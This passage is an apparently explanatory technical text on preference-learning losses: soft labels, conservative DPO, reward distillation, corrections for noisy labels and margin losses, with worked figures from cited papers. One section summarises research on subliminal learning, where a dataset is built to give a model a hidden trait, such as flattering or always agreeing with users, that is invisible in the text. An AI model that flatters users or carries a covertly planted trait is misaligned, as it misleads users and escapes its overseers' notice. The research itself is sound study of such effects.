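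The two average slopes are equal at every gap because the slope is linear in the label. The variance of the slope is p(1 − p) = 0.21 for separate votes and zero for the row that stores the share. The standard deviation for separate votes is 0.46, more than twice the average slope at Δ = 0. The same comparison holds for the full parameter gradient, because its other factor does not depend on the label.

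Near the optimum, only this noise remains. At Δ = 0.85, the separate votes give slopes of −0.3 and +0.7, which cancel on average, but each step still moves the gap. If all ten rows fall in the same batch, their slopes cancel within the step and the soft label loses its advantage.

The steadier gradient does not mean that developers should buy ten votes on one pair instead of one vote on each of ten pairs. Write V for the variance between pairs in the expected gradient and s for the average variance that a single vote adds. With N votes in total and n votes per pair, there are N/n pairs, and the variance of the average gradient is

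(V + s/n) / (N/n) = (nV + s) / N.

This grows with n, so one vote per pair gives the steadiest gradient for a fixed number of votes. Soft labels are useful when the extra votes already exist, or when a single judgement can provide a graded label for about the same price as a binary one.

### Graded labels that are right on average

Liu, Pan and colleagues analyse single graded judgements in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024). They convert each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1 and use it as the label in the interpolated loss. They assume only that Z is unbiased, meaning that its average over annotators equals the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose that share is 0.8 and annotators can answer "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0). The assumption holds if 60 per cent answer "better" and 40 per cent answer "same".

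Unbiased labels of any kind give the same expected loss, and therefore the same optimal gap. They also give no more gradient noise than binary votes. Since Z lies between 0 and 1, Z² is never larger than Z, so

Var(Z) = E[Z²] − p² ≤ p − p² = p(1 − p),

which is the variance of a binary vote. In the example, the three-option label has a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a vote.

Liu and colleagues prove a related result about generalisation in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit noise. To compute it, one gives every training pair a random sign, finds the model whose losses match the signs most closely, and averages the degree of match over many draws. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that the loss on new data will be close to the training loss. They show that unbiased graded labels never have higher complexity than binary labels,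 and that the exact population share never has higher complexity than graded labels.

The proof uses the fact that the interpolated loss can also be written as log(1 + e^Δ) − pΔ, which is linear in p for any fixed model. For a given set of signs, the closest match is the maximum of many such linear functions, so it is convex in p. Replacing a random quantity with its average cannot raise the expected value of a convex function. A graded label of 0.7 is the average of a binary label that is 1 with probability 0.7, so switching from binary to graded labels cannot raise the complexity.

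The theorem establishes the direction of the difference between the two complexities but not its size, which could be zero. It also does not determine what gap the model learns. Liu and colleagues show that the theorem covers the hinge loss, which penalises a pair by the amount its gap Δ falls short of a fixed number C. Interpolating the two orderings gives p·max(0, C − Δ) + (1 − p)·max(0, C + Δ). The slope of this loss is 1 − 2p between −C and C and 1 − p above C, so the optimal gap is C for every p between 0.5 and 1. Labels of 0.55 and 0.95 therefore lead to the same optimum, and interpolation makes the gap track p only with a suitable underlying loss, such as the logistic loss.

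Liu and colleagues describe their assumption as no stricter than the usual one for binary labels, which is formally correct. But a graded label is unbiased only if the numbers assigned to the grades are right, whereas a binary vote from a randomly chosen person is unbiased almost by definition. Developers would have to check those numbers against real votes, as with Apple's targets.

Liu and colleagues compare the assumption to Francis Galton's 1907 report of a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The contestants were all estimating the ox's weight, but an annotator who ticks "slightly better" may not be estimating the share of people who would prefer that response. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer it. This would bring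 the labels closer to what the loss requires, if annotators can estimate the share.

Their experiments simulate the annotators. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses in a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They treated the sigmoid of the scaled score difference as the true preference probability, and drew unbiased labels from it with two, three or five levels. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label, and on the exact probabilities, five times each. The table shows average accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench, a public reward-model test set that contains different data.

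| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The differences on held-out pairs are about as large as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, models trained on exact probabilities scored about five points higher than those trained on binary labels. With the hinge loss, the Llama model gained only 2.2 points, from 75.8 to 78.0 per cent.

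Two features of the design probably enlarge the gains on RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter model was first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so a student that copied it more closely would likely do well there. The binary labels were also drawn at random from the large model's probabilities, so they did not always mark the response it preferred. The held-out cross-entropy was about 0.57, which is the entropy of a pair with p = 0.74. If most of that loss was entropy, roughly one binary label in four contradicted the large model's ranking. The experiment therefore supports exact probabilities over randomly drawn labels, but it does not compare them with labels that always record the more likely winner.

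Another experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 pairs. When every pair was a tie, the rewards collapsed towards a constant, the loss was 0.693 (its value at Δ = 0), and accuracy was no better than chance. Replacing a quarter of the binary-labelled pairs with ties raised held-out accuracy by about one point, again within the variation between runs. But it reduced the cross-entropy against the simulated probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

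The interpolated loss is at most |Δ| + log 2, so a loss of 6.48 means that the Gemma model's average absolute gap was at least 5.8. The ties appear to have kept gaps small on other pairs too, through the shared parameters. Accuracy barely reflects this change because it ignores the size of the gaps.

### Conservative DPO

DPO with the interpolated loss is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Eric Mitchell introduced it in 2023 with one constant label for the whole dataset, to allow for wrong labels, but the formula works equally well with a different p for each pair. The gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

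β(σ(Δ) − p) × [∇ log π(A) − ∇ log π(B)].

The optimal gap is still logit(p), but Δ is now β times a difference between log-ratios. At the optimum,

log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) = logit(p)/β.

For p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, this is about 8.5 nats (units of natural logarithm), which corresponds to the factor of 4,800 in the odds from the seven-to-three example. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition as a ratio of probabilities raised to the power 1/β. It also points out that any soft label strictly between 0 and 1 keeps the optimum finite, so IPO's squared error is not needed for that.

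Even when the optimum is finite, it doesn't determine the individual probabilities. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, β is 1, the label is 10/11 and the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The optimum only requires A to be 20 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, which make both responses less likely than they were under the reference model. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, with hard labels and no response in more than one pair, some policies that minimise the DPO loss give nearly all their probability to responses absent from the training data. Soft labels prevent an infinite ratio between A and B, but they don't prevent both from losing probability in this way.

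Even when the optimum is finite, reaching it may require a very large difference. For p = 0.7, the required difference is 0.85 nats at β = 1, 85 nats at β = 0.01 and 847 nats at β = 0.001. Over a response of 200 tokens, 847 nats would mean changing the odds by a factor of about 70 at every token. Developers do use values of β this small. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA language model, gives a search range of 0.0003 to 0.003 for β in its DPO stage.

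The gap may approach its optimum slowly when β is small. In an idealised calculation where gradient descent moves Δ directly from zero with p = 0.7, the gap is halfway to its optimum after 3 units of time and nine-tenths of the way after 10. If gradient descent moves the log-ratio difference instead, β enters once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to Δ, so both times are 1/β² times as long, or about 300 and 1,000 units at β = 0.1. Real training changes many log-probabilities with each step and uses other optimisers, so these figures indicate only how the difficulty grows as β shrinks.

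When training stops well short of the optimum, the learned gaps depend mostly on the slope of the loss at the start. Every pair starts at Δ = 0, where the slope is 0.5 − p, so the gaps at first grow roughly in proportion to p − 0.5. For labels of 0.55, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the early gaps are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 8 : 9, whereas the optimal gaps are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 11 : 15. On the same scale, a hard label has an early gap of 10 and an infinite optimal gap.

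Early in training, cDPO therefore behaves like ordinary DPO with each pair weighted by 2p − 1. Changing a label from 1 to 0.95 makes the optimum finite but reduces the initial slope by only a tenth, which may have little effect in a short run. A label of 0.55 reduces the slope by nine-tenths. If every pair has the same label, all the slopes shrink by the same factor, and an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each step by recent gradient size, cancels most of the change. Labels that vary between pairs still alter how much each pair contributes.

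Reaching the optimum is not always desirable either. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* shows this in a toy problem with 100 actions, where some of the most common actions in the training data have low rewards. cDPO fitted the data accurately, but the policy's most likely action was still a low-reward one, because the reward gaps it learned were correct but too small to outweigh how often that action appeared in the data. Ordinary DPO moved probability to the high-reward actions.

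### Distilling a known gap

Setting p = σ(g) trains the learned reward gap Δ towards a known gap g, because the slope of the loss in Δ is then σ(Δ) − σ(g), which is zero at Δ = g. Computing labels from another reward model's scores is one way to distil a known gap like this. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods in these terms. cDPO with a constant label c trains every pair towards the same gap, logit(c), and ordinary DPO trains every pair towards an infinite gap.

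Fisch and colleagues instead distil the gap with a squared error, (Δ − g)². Both losses are minimized at Δ = g, but they weight errors differently. When the gap is 3 too small, the squared error has a slope of −6 whatever the target. The interpolated loss has a slope of −0.64 if the target is 1.5 and the current gap is −1.5, but only −0.11 if the target is 5 and the current gap is 2. The interpolated loss therefore concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and does little to correct gaps that are already large.

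To extend the method to more than two responses, Sun and colleagues convert the target rewards and the model's rewards into probabilities with a softmax and use the KL divergence between them as the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each response's reward is the model's probability minus the target probability. With target rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the target probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A model that starts with equal rewards gives each response a probability of 0.33, so training initially raises the reward of the best response and lowers the other two, with the largest decrease for the worst. With two responses, the slope reduces to σ(Δ) − σ(g).

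Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, provide a case in which g is known exactly. They study datasets that give a model a trait, such as flattering its users, even though nothing in the text visibly expresses it. One way to build such a dataset is to choose a system prompt, for instance one telling a model always to agree with the user, and to measure how much it shifts the model's preference between two existing responses:

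w = [log π(A | prompt) − log π(B | prompt)] − [log π(A) − log π(B)].

The builder then keeps the pairs for which w most strongly favours the chosen response. The quantity βw is the DPO reward gap of the prompted model, with the unprompted model as the reference. Hu and colleagues prove that if each pair has the label p = σ(βw), the original prompt minimises the cDPO loss over all system prompts. With that prompt, the model's gap equals the target on every pair, so the KL divergence is zero and the loss equals the entropy of the labels. The result holds for any set of pairs, but another prompt could reach the same minimum.

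Their main experiments use ordinary DPO on the selected pairs because the two losses roughly agree when p is close to 1. But they calculate that the labels would average only about 0.73 at β = 0.08, the value they used. At the original prompt, the cDPO slope is zero on every pair, while the average DPO slope is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, more than half its size at the start of training. A prompt that exaggerates the trait could therefore have a lower DPO loss than the original prompt. The searches still often recovered prompts that described the trait, but the proof does not explain why.

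NVIDIA applied distillation at a much larger scale in Nemotron-4. A reward model had already scored most of the preference data, and some rejected responses scored only slightly below the chosen ones. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, DPO did not account for the size of these differences, overfitted, and made the model "unlearn" good responses that had narrowly lost. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization, uses the reward model's gap as g and minimises the KL divergence between σ(g) and σ(Δ). This equals the interpolated loss minus the entropy of σ(g), which does not depend on the policy, so the gradients are identical.

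The team ran three rounds on 300,000 pairs, starting from a model already trained with DPO. Strict accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 61.7 to 78.2 per cent in the first round and reached 79.9 per cent by the third. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 88.5 to 92.3 per cent over the three rounds. The team reports no comparison with further rounds of DPO on the same data, and the new stage also used more pairs and a looser filter on the chosen responses than the earlier DPO stage, so the gains cannot be credited to the loss alone.

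Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference, which reset every gap to zero but left the target at g. If each round reached its target, the log-ratio difference from the original DPO model would be g/β after one round and 3g/β after three, the same as after a single round with β divided by three. The target limits how far each round can move the policy's odds, but the total movement grows with each added round.

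## Correcting for wrong labels at a known rate

The interpolated loss trains the reward gap towards the given label, even when that label is wrong. Annotators misread prompts, guess or click the wrong button. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that found noise in 20 to 40 per cent of preference labels. In the simplest model of these errors, every label is wrong with the same probability ε, however hard the comparison is.

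Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer A (p* = 0.9) and 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.1). The recorded share for A is then (1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p* = 0.82. Training on hard labels fits this recorded share, as Liang and colleagues prove for DPO, so the learned reward gap settles at logit(0.82) = 1.52 instead of the true logit(0.9) = 2.20. As long as ε is below 0.5, the errors shrink the gap without changing its sign.

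### Three ways to put ε into the loss

Label smoothing gives the recorded winner a target probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Applied to DPO with the same target for every pair, this is cDPO as Mitchell's 2023 note proposed it.

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced, subtracts the loss for the reversed ordering where smoothing adds it. With L(Δ) for the hard-label loss, the rDPO loss is

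[(1 − ε)L(Δ) − εL(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε) = L(Δ) − εΔ/(1 − 2ε).

The two sides are equal because L(−Δ) = L(Δ) + Δ. The slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), so the target for the recorded winner is above 1. At ε = 0.1, the target for A is 1.125 when the record favours A and −0.125 when it favours B. Neither is a probability, but if A truly won, the targets average exactly 1, because nine records in ten favour A and one in ten favours B.

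The other approach keeps the labels unchanged and includes the noise in the prediction. If σ(Δ) is the model's probability that a person prefers A, the probability that the label favours A is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), and the loss for that label is the negative logarithm of this probability. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) uses this approach and assumes a 10 per cent chance that the annotator answers at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this corresponds to ε = 0.05.

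The table gives the optimal gap for each method with ε = 0.1 and unlimited labels.

| True preference | Recorded share | Hard labels | Label smoothing | rDPO or mixed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.13 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 2.11 | 1.47 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 | infinite |

Only rDPO and the mixed prediction recover the true gap. At β = 0.1 and a true preference of 0.9, smoothing multiplies the odds of A over B by about 82,000, hard labels by 3.8 million and rDPO by 3.5 billion. Noise also shrinks the gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. Hard labels keep 80 per cent of the true gap in the first row but only 46 per cent in the third, so no single change of β can restore every gap exactly.

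TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, offers two of these corrections for DPO, and both take ε from the `label_smoothing` setting. TRL computes the smoothed loss when the loss type is the standard "sigmoid", and the rDPO loss, including the division by 1 − 2ε, when it is "robust". Both are ordinary DPO when ε is 0. Raising ε moves the gap in opposite directions under the two losses. At ε = 0.1, the target is 0.9 with the smoothed loss and 1.125 with rDPO.

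### Smoothing labels that are already noisy

Smoothing the labels in the example gives an average target of 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The annotators' errors had already lowered the share from 0.9 to 0.82, and smoothing applies the same formula again. The resulting reward gap of 1.13 is the same as hard labels would give at a noise rate of 2ε(1 − ε), or 18 per cent.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the mixed-prediction loss, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Minimising the smoothed loss need not minimise the mixed-prediction loss, and here their minima are at gaps of 1.13 and 2.20 respectively. They also object that both losses are biased, meaning that their average over random label flips differs from the loss on clean labels. With enough data, this bias is harmless for the mixed-prediction loss,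 since its minimum is still at the true gap.

Smoothing is still the right choice when wrong labels cannot show up as conflicts between labels. Suppose everyone agrees which response is better, each pair has one label, and the network memorises every pair separately. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, each label has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and 0.9 is the correct degree of confidence in it. Without smoothing, the gap would grow without limit. If the network instead learns from many similar pairs at once, their conflicting labels already limit the gap to the value that matches the recorded share, and smoothing corrects for the same errors twice. Real networks do some of both, so the best amount of smoothing is hard to derive from ε alone. Developers may also want smaller gaps to keep the policy near the reference model, though raising β does that more directly.

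### rDPO on a pair seen only once

rDPO recovers the true gap only by averaging over many labels. On a single pair recorded as a win for A, its loss at ε = 0.1 is −log σ(Δ) − 0.125Δ, which has no lower bound. It is about −1.25 at a gap of 10 and −12.5 at a gap of 100. Unlike the hard-label slope, which fades as the gap grows, the slope of rDPO always stays steeper than −0.125. If gradient descent moved Δ directly from zero, rDPO would reach a gap of 5 after 24 units of time instead of 152, and a gap of 10 after 64 instead of about 22,000.

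A reversed label pushes the model just as persistently in the wrong direction. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that when fewer than half the labels are reversed, the average push is still in the right direction and stronger than DPO's. That argument depends on conflicting labels affecting some of the same weights in the network.

Even with several labels on one pair, the optimal gap is finite only if the recorded share lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. For the panel in which seven of ten annotators prefer A, the corrected share is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75 and the gap is 1.10, compared with 0.85 for hard labels. Nine votes out of ten give a corrected share of exactly 1 and ten out of ten give 1.125, so neither has a finite optimal gap. If each record favours A with probability 0.82, a panel of ten produces nine or more votes for A 44 per cent of the time.

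Overestimating ε causes the same problem even with unlimited data. With a recorded share of 0.82, assuming ε = 0.05 gives a gap of 1.78, the correct value of 0.1 gives 2.20, and 0.15 gives 3.11. If the assumed ε is 0.18 or more, no finite gap is optimal. Underestimating ε is therefore much safer than overestimating it by the same amount.

The mixed prediction also has no finite optimum in these cases, but its loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε), about 0.105 here, and its slope approaches zero. Its slope is also much shallower when a label contradicts a confident model. At Δ = −5, a record in favour of A produces a slope of −0.99 with hard labels, −1.12 with rDPO and only −0.05 with the mixed prediction. This limits the harm from reversed labels, but correct labels also do little to fix a pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way.

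### How rDPO performed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO in 2024 on models that are now small and old. In their first experiment, GPT-2 Large wrote continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then reversed each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. They also trained separate reward models and optimised policies against them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The mean reward was then 0.78 with hard labels, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction.

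This design suits rDPO unusually well. The classifier determines every true preference with certainty, so the correct gap is infinite. Reversing 40 per cent of the labels cuts the optimal gap to 0.41, and smoothing cuts it further, to 0.08. A policy also cannot lose reward by being too positive, so gaps that are too large do not reduce its reward. However, the size of the gap does not fully explain the results, because smoothing did better than hard labels in the PPO runs despite its smaller gap.

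In the second experiment, the team used Anthropic's dialogue data without adding any noise. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, chose 0.1 based on accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for cDPO. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 45.8 per cent for DPO, 39.2 for cDPO and 51.2 for rDPO.

More recently, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found the same order in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They reversed a fixed share of the labels at random and gave rDPO and cDPO the true rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three runs. A win rate of 50% would mean that the noise had done no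 damage.

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 |

Knowing ε recovers only part of what is lost to wrong labels, and a smaller part as ε rises. A result from Chowdhury and colleagues may explain why. They prove that, for a simplified class of policies, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy labels as DPO needs clean ones for the same guarantee. That factor is 1.6 at a noise rate of 10 per cent, 6.25 at 30 per cent and 25 at 40 per cent.

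Simulations by Luo and colleagues suggest that much of rDPO's benefit comes from correcting the scale of the learned reward. They drew preferences from a linear reward with known weights, so they could measure the error in the direction of the estimated weights separately from the total error. Under random flips, DPO and rDPO had the same average error in direction, 0.383. rDPO cut the total relative error from 0.632 to 0.406, so it mainly corrected the length of the estimate. In a linear model, changing the length multiplies every gap by the same factor, as changing β would. A comparison at a single β, such as the one in the table, may therefore overstate rDPO's advantage.

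A form of the mixed prediction did slightly better than rDPO in the same simulations, with a total error of 0.385. When all the labels were correct, both corrections increased the error, from 0.162 for DPO to 0.311 for the mixed prediction and 0.445 for rDPO.

### Swapping labels on purpose

The loss of scale is easy to miss because accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured both accuracy and the scale of the gap in reward models trained with the hard-label loss. Wu used 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and swapped the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of them. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

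The mean reward gap on unaltered test pairs fell steadily as the share of swaps rose. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61 per cent up to 30 per cent swaps. It dropped by 0.9 points at 10 per cent swaps, 2.5 at 20 and 4.5 at 30, and reached chance at 50. Based on a curve fitted to the mean gaps, the gap halves at 16.3 per cent swaps for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma.

Gemma's figure is above the maximum implied by the formula for the recorded share. If a model fitted that share exactly, every pair would lose at least half its gap by the time 25 per cent of labels were swapped, and pairs with strong preferences would lose it sooner. Gemma probably had not reached its optimal gaps after one pass over the data, and the shape of the fitted curve may also have raised the figure. Wu suggests that larger models resist noise better, but this cannot be established from two models that also differ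 in architecture.

Besides changing the scale of the rewards, noise raised the correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and response length from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 at 30 per cent. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with 50 per cent of labels swapped gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, but the model trained without swaps rated those picks no better than random choices.

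The effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs are mislabelled as well as how many. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30 per cent with the smallest. Swapping the small-gap pairs almost eliminated the learned gap, while swapping the large-gap pairs left most of it. This result is surprising and needs replication, because a reversed label produces a steeper slope on a large-gap pair than on a small-gap one. But both datasets have an overall ε of 0.3, so a loss that uses only ε would treat them identically.

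Errors may go unnoticed. In another part of the study, 50 people compared responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of these substitutions. This figure measures how often people overlook a wrong record, not how often annotation software creates one, so it does not estimate ε.

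### Hedging when the rate is unknown

DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues' method, doesn't require an estimate of ε. It starts from a soft label q and assumes the true probability lies within √(ρq(1 − q)) of it, where the developer chooses ρ. At each step it trains on the value in that range that gives the highest loss. This value is always the end of the range that most contradicts the model's current preference, so finding it adds almost no computation.

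Kim and colleagues show that this equals the usual loss plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) × |Δ|, where Δ is the gap, as long as the range stays between 0 and 1. The penalty is largest for labels near 0.5 and zero for labels of 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO doesn't change the loss on hard labels.

The penalty always shrinks the gap. With q = 0.82 and ρ = 0.1, the worst-case probability is 0.70 and the gap falls from 1.52 to 0.84, further from the true gap of 2.20. If the range of possible probabilities includes 0.5, the optimal gap is exactly zero. At ρ = 0.1, this happens for every soft label between about 0.35 and 0.65. DPO-PRO therefore hedges against errors in either direction, but it cannot restore a gap that reversed labels have already reduced.

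Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was trained on UltraFeedback labels mixed with their reversals. The table shows win rates against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Labels reversed | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| 30% | 36.2 | 35.2 | 33.5 |
| 60% | 27.0 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO leads only at 60 per cent, where most labels are wrong. All soft labels then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so at ρ = 0.1 the optimal gap is zero for every pair, and the optimal policy is the untrained reference model. DPO-PRO may do better there because it learns less of a reversed preference. At the more realistic rate of 30 per cent, hedging made the results worse.

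### A separate noise rate for each pair

Luo and colleagues drop the assumption of a constant ε. Their method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), uses the mixed prediction but gives each pair its own weight w in place of 1 − ε. A weight of 1 treats the label as correct, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 reverses it. A penalty on low weights keeps most of them at exactly 1. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so it stays finite even for a full reversal.

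Training begins with ordinary DPO, because the weights depend on a trained policy's gaps. The method then divides each gap by a robust estimate of the spread across pairs, lowers the weight of pairs whose gap clearly contradicts the label, retrains, and repeats these steps. With the settings used for the language model, a pair that contradicts its label by two units of spread gets a weight of 0.66 on the first round. If its gap before scaling is also −2, the slope of its loss shrinks from −0.88 to −0.09.

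A single record in favour of B may be an error, or it may come from the minority who prefer B. Luo and colleagues prove that, if correct and reversed records were equally likely beforehand, a method that knew the true gap Δ exactly would still misjudge whether a record was reversed at a rate of 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This rate is 10 per cent for a true preference of 0.9 and 40 per cent for 0.6. No method can therefore reliably find reversed labels among close pairs without collecting more votes.

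On the same UltraFeedback test as above, RW-DPO had win rates of 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 as the share of reversed labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent, compared with 49.4, 46.6 and 40.0 for rDPO. This advantage does not seem to come mainly from better detection of wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30 per cent of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13 per cent of the correct ones, and it also beat DPO when no labels had been deliberately reversed, with a win rate of 52.8. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, mixes every label with its reversal to some degree. Its corrections distinguished reversed labels from correct ones no better than chance, but it averaged 54.0, against 54.1 for RW-DPO.

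## Subtracting a margin from the reward gap

A margin loss keeps the hard label and changes the reward gap inside the loss. Developers choose a number m for each pair, usually larger for stronger preferences, and subtract it from the gap before applying the sigmoid:

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ − m) = log(1 + e^(m − Δ)).

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is −σ(m − Δ). Subtracting the margin m shifts the hard-label loss and slope curves m units to the right. At m = 3, the slope is −0.95 at a gap of 0, −0.5 at a gap of 3 and −0.12 at a gap of 5.

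### Why the margin is not a target

When the gap equals the margin, the slope of the margin loss is −0.5, as steep as the hard-label slope at the start of training. If every label on a pair favours A, the loss has no finite optimal gap for any value of m.

The margin makes the most difference on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. On a pair with a large negative gap, the slope is close to −1 with or without a margin. At large positive gaps, the slope is about e^m times the hard-label slope, a factor of about 20 at m = 3, so training keeps widening gaps that would barely change with hard labels alone.

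Meta's Llama 2 is the best-known use of rating-based margins. Its annotators chose from four grades, and the developers gave pairs with stronger ratings larger margins in the reward-model loss. The table illustrates such a scheme with evenly spaced margins from 0 to 3. As before, it assumes that gradient descent moves Δ directly from zero, so the time to reach a gap of Δ is Δ + e^(−m)(e^Δ − 1).

| Grade of the preferred response | Margin m | Slope at Δ = 0 | Gap after 8.4 units of time | Gap after 152 units |
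|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 0 | −0.50 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Slightly better | 1 | −0.73 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Better | 2 | −0.88 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Significantly better | 3 | −0.95 | 4.4 | 8.0 |

The margins determine how far apart the reward gaps of different pairs end up, and longer training makes all the gaps larger. After 152 units of training, the gaps differ by almost exactly as much as the margins do. Even the "unsure" pairs reach a gap of 5, because each one is still labeled with a winner.

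### The derivation behind ODPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, apply the margin loss to DPO and call the method ODPO. They derive it by adding random noise to each response's implicit reward. If the two noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the difference between the noisy rewards follows the logistic distribution that underlies Bradley-Terry. The probability that the noisy reward of A exceeds that of B by more than m is

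P(R(A) − R(B) > m) = 1 − σ(m − Δ) = σ(Δ − m).

The negative logarithm of this probability is the margin loss.

The derivation treats m as a threshold that the noisy difference exceeded. But ODPO computes m from the scores of the two responses, and a score difference is closer to a measurement than to a threshold. If a noisy difference of exactly m had been observed, the right loss would be the negative logarithm of the logistic density at m, which is

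−log σ(Δ − m) − log σ(m − Δ).

If m is a measurement of the reward gap Δ, the loss has slope 2σ(Δ − m) − 1, which is zero at Δ = m, so the optimum is finite. The same noise model gives no finite optimum if m is a threshold that Δ should exceed.

The offset in ODPO is m = α·f(d), where d is the score difference, f is an increasing function and α sets the offset's scale. In the experiments on film reviews, a sentiment classifier scored each response between 0 and 2, and Amini and colleagues used f(d) = log d with α = 1. Then e^m = d, and the loss becomes log(1 + d·e^(−Δ)).

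This offset is negative whenever d is below 1. A difference of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.30 and a slope of −0.09 at Δ = 0, compared with −0.50 for ordinary DPO. The largest possible difference, 2, gives an offset of only 0.69 and a slope of −0.67. In these runs, the offset therefore mainly weakens the training signal from close pairs and does little to raise the gap required of clear ones.

### What happens when labels conflict

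A margin loss has a finite optimum when labels on a pair disagree. Suppose a share p of the labels favours A, the rest favour B, and every label gives the same margin to whichever response won. The average loss is

−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m),

and its slope is zero when

p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ).

Writing x = e^Δ and a = e^(−m) turns this into a quadratic equation, (1 − p)a·x² − (2p − 1)x − p·a = 0, with one positive solution:

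x = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)a²)] / [2(1 − p)a].

| Share for A | Optimal gap, m = 0 | m = 0.7 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 3.29 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.60 | 5.89 |

For the seven-to-three vote, a margin of 0.7 raises the optimal gap from 0.85 to 1.22, and a margin of 3 raises it to 3.29. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by 4,800 without a margin, by about 190,000 with a margin of 0.7, and by about 2 × 10¹⁴ with a margin of 3. Because the optimal gap with a margin exceeds the log odds of the vote, the sigmoid of a trained reward gap overstates the share of people who would choose A.

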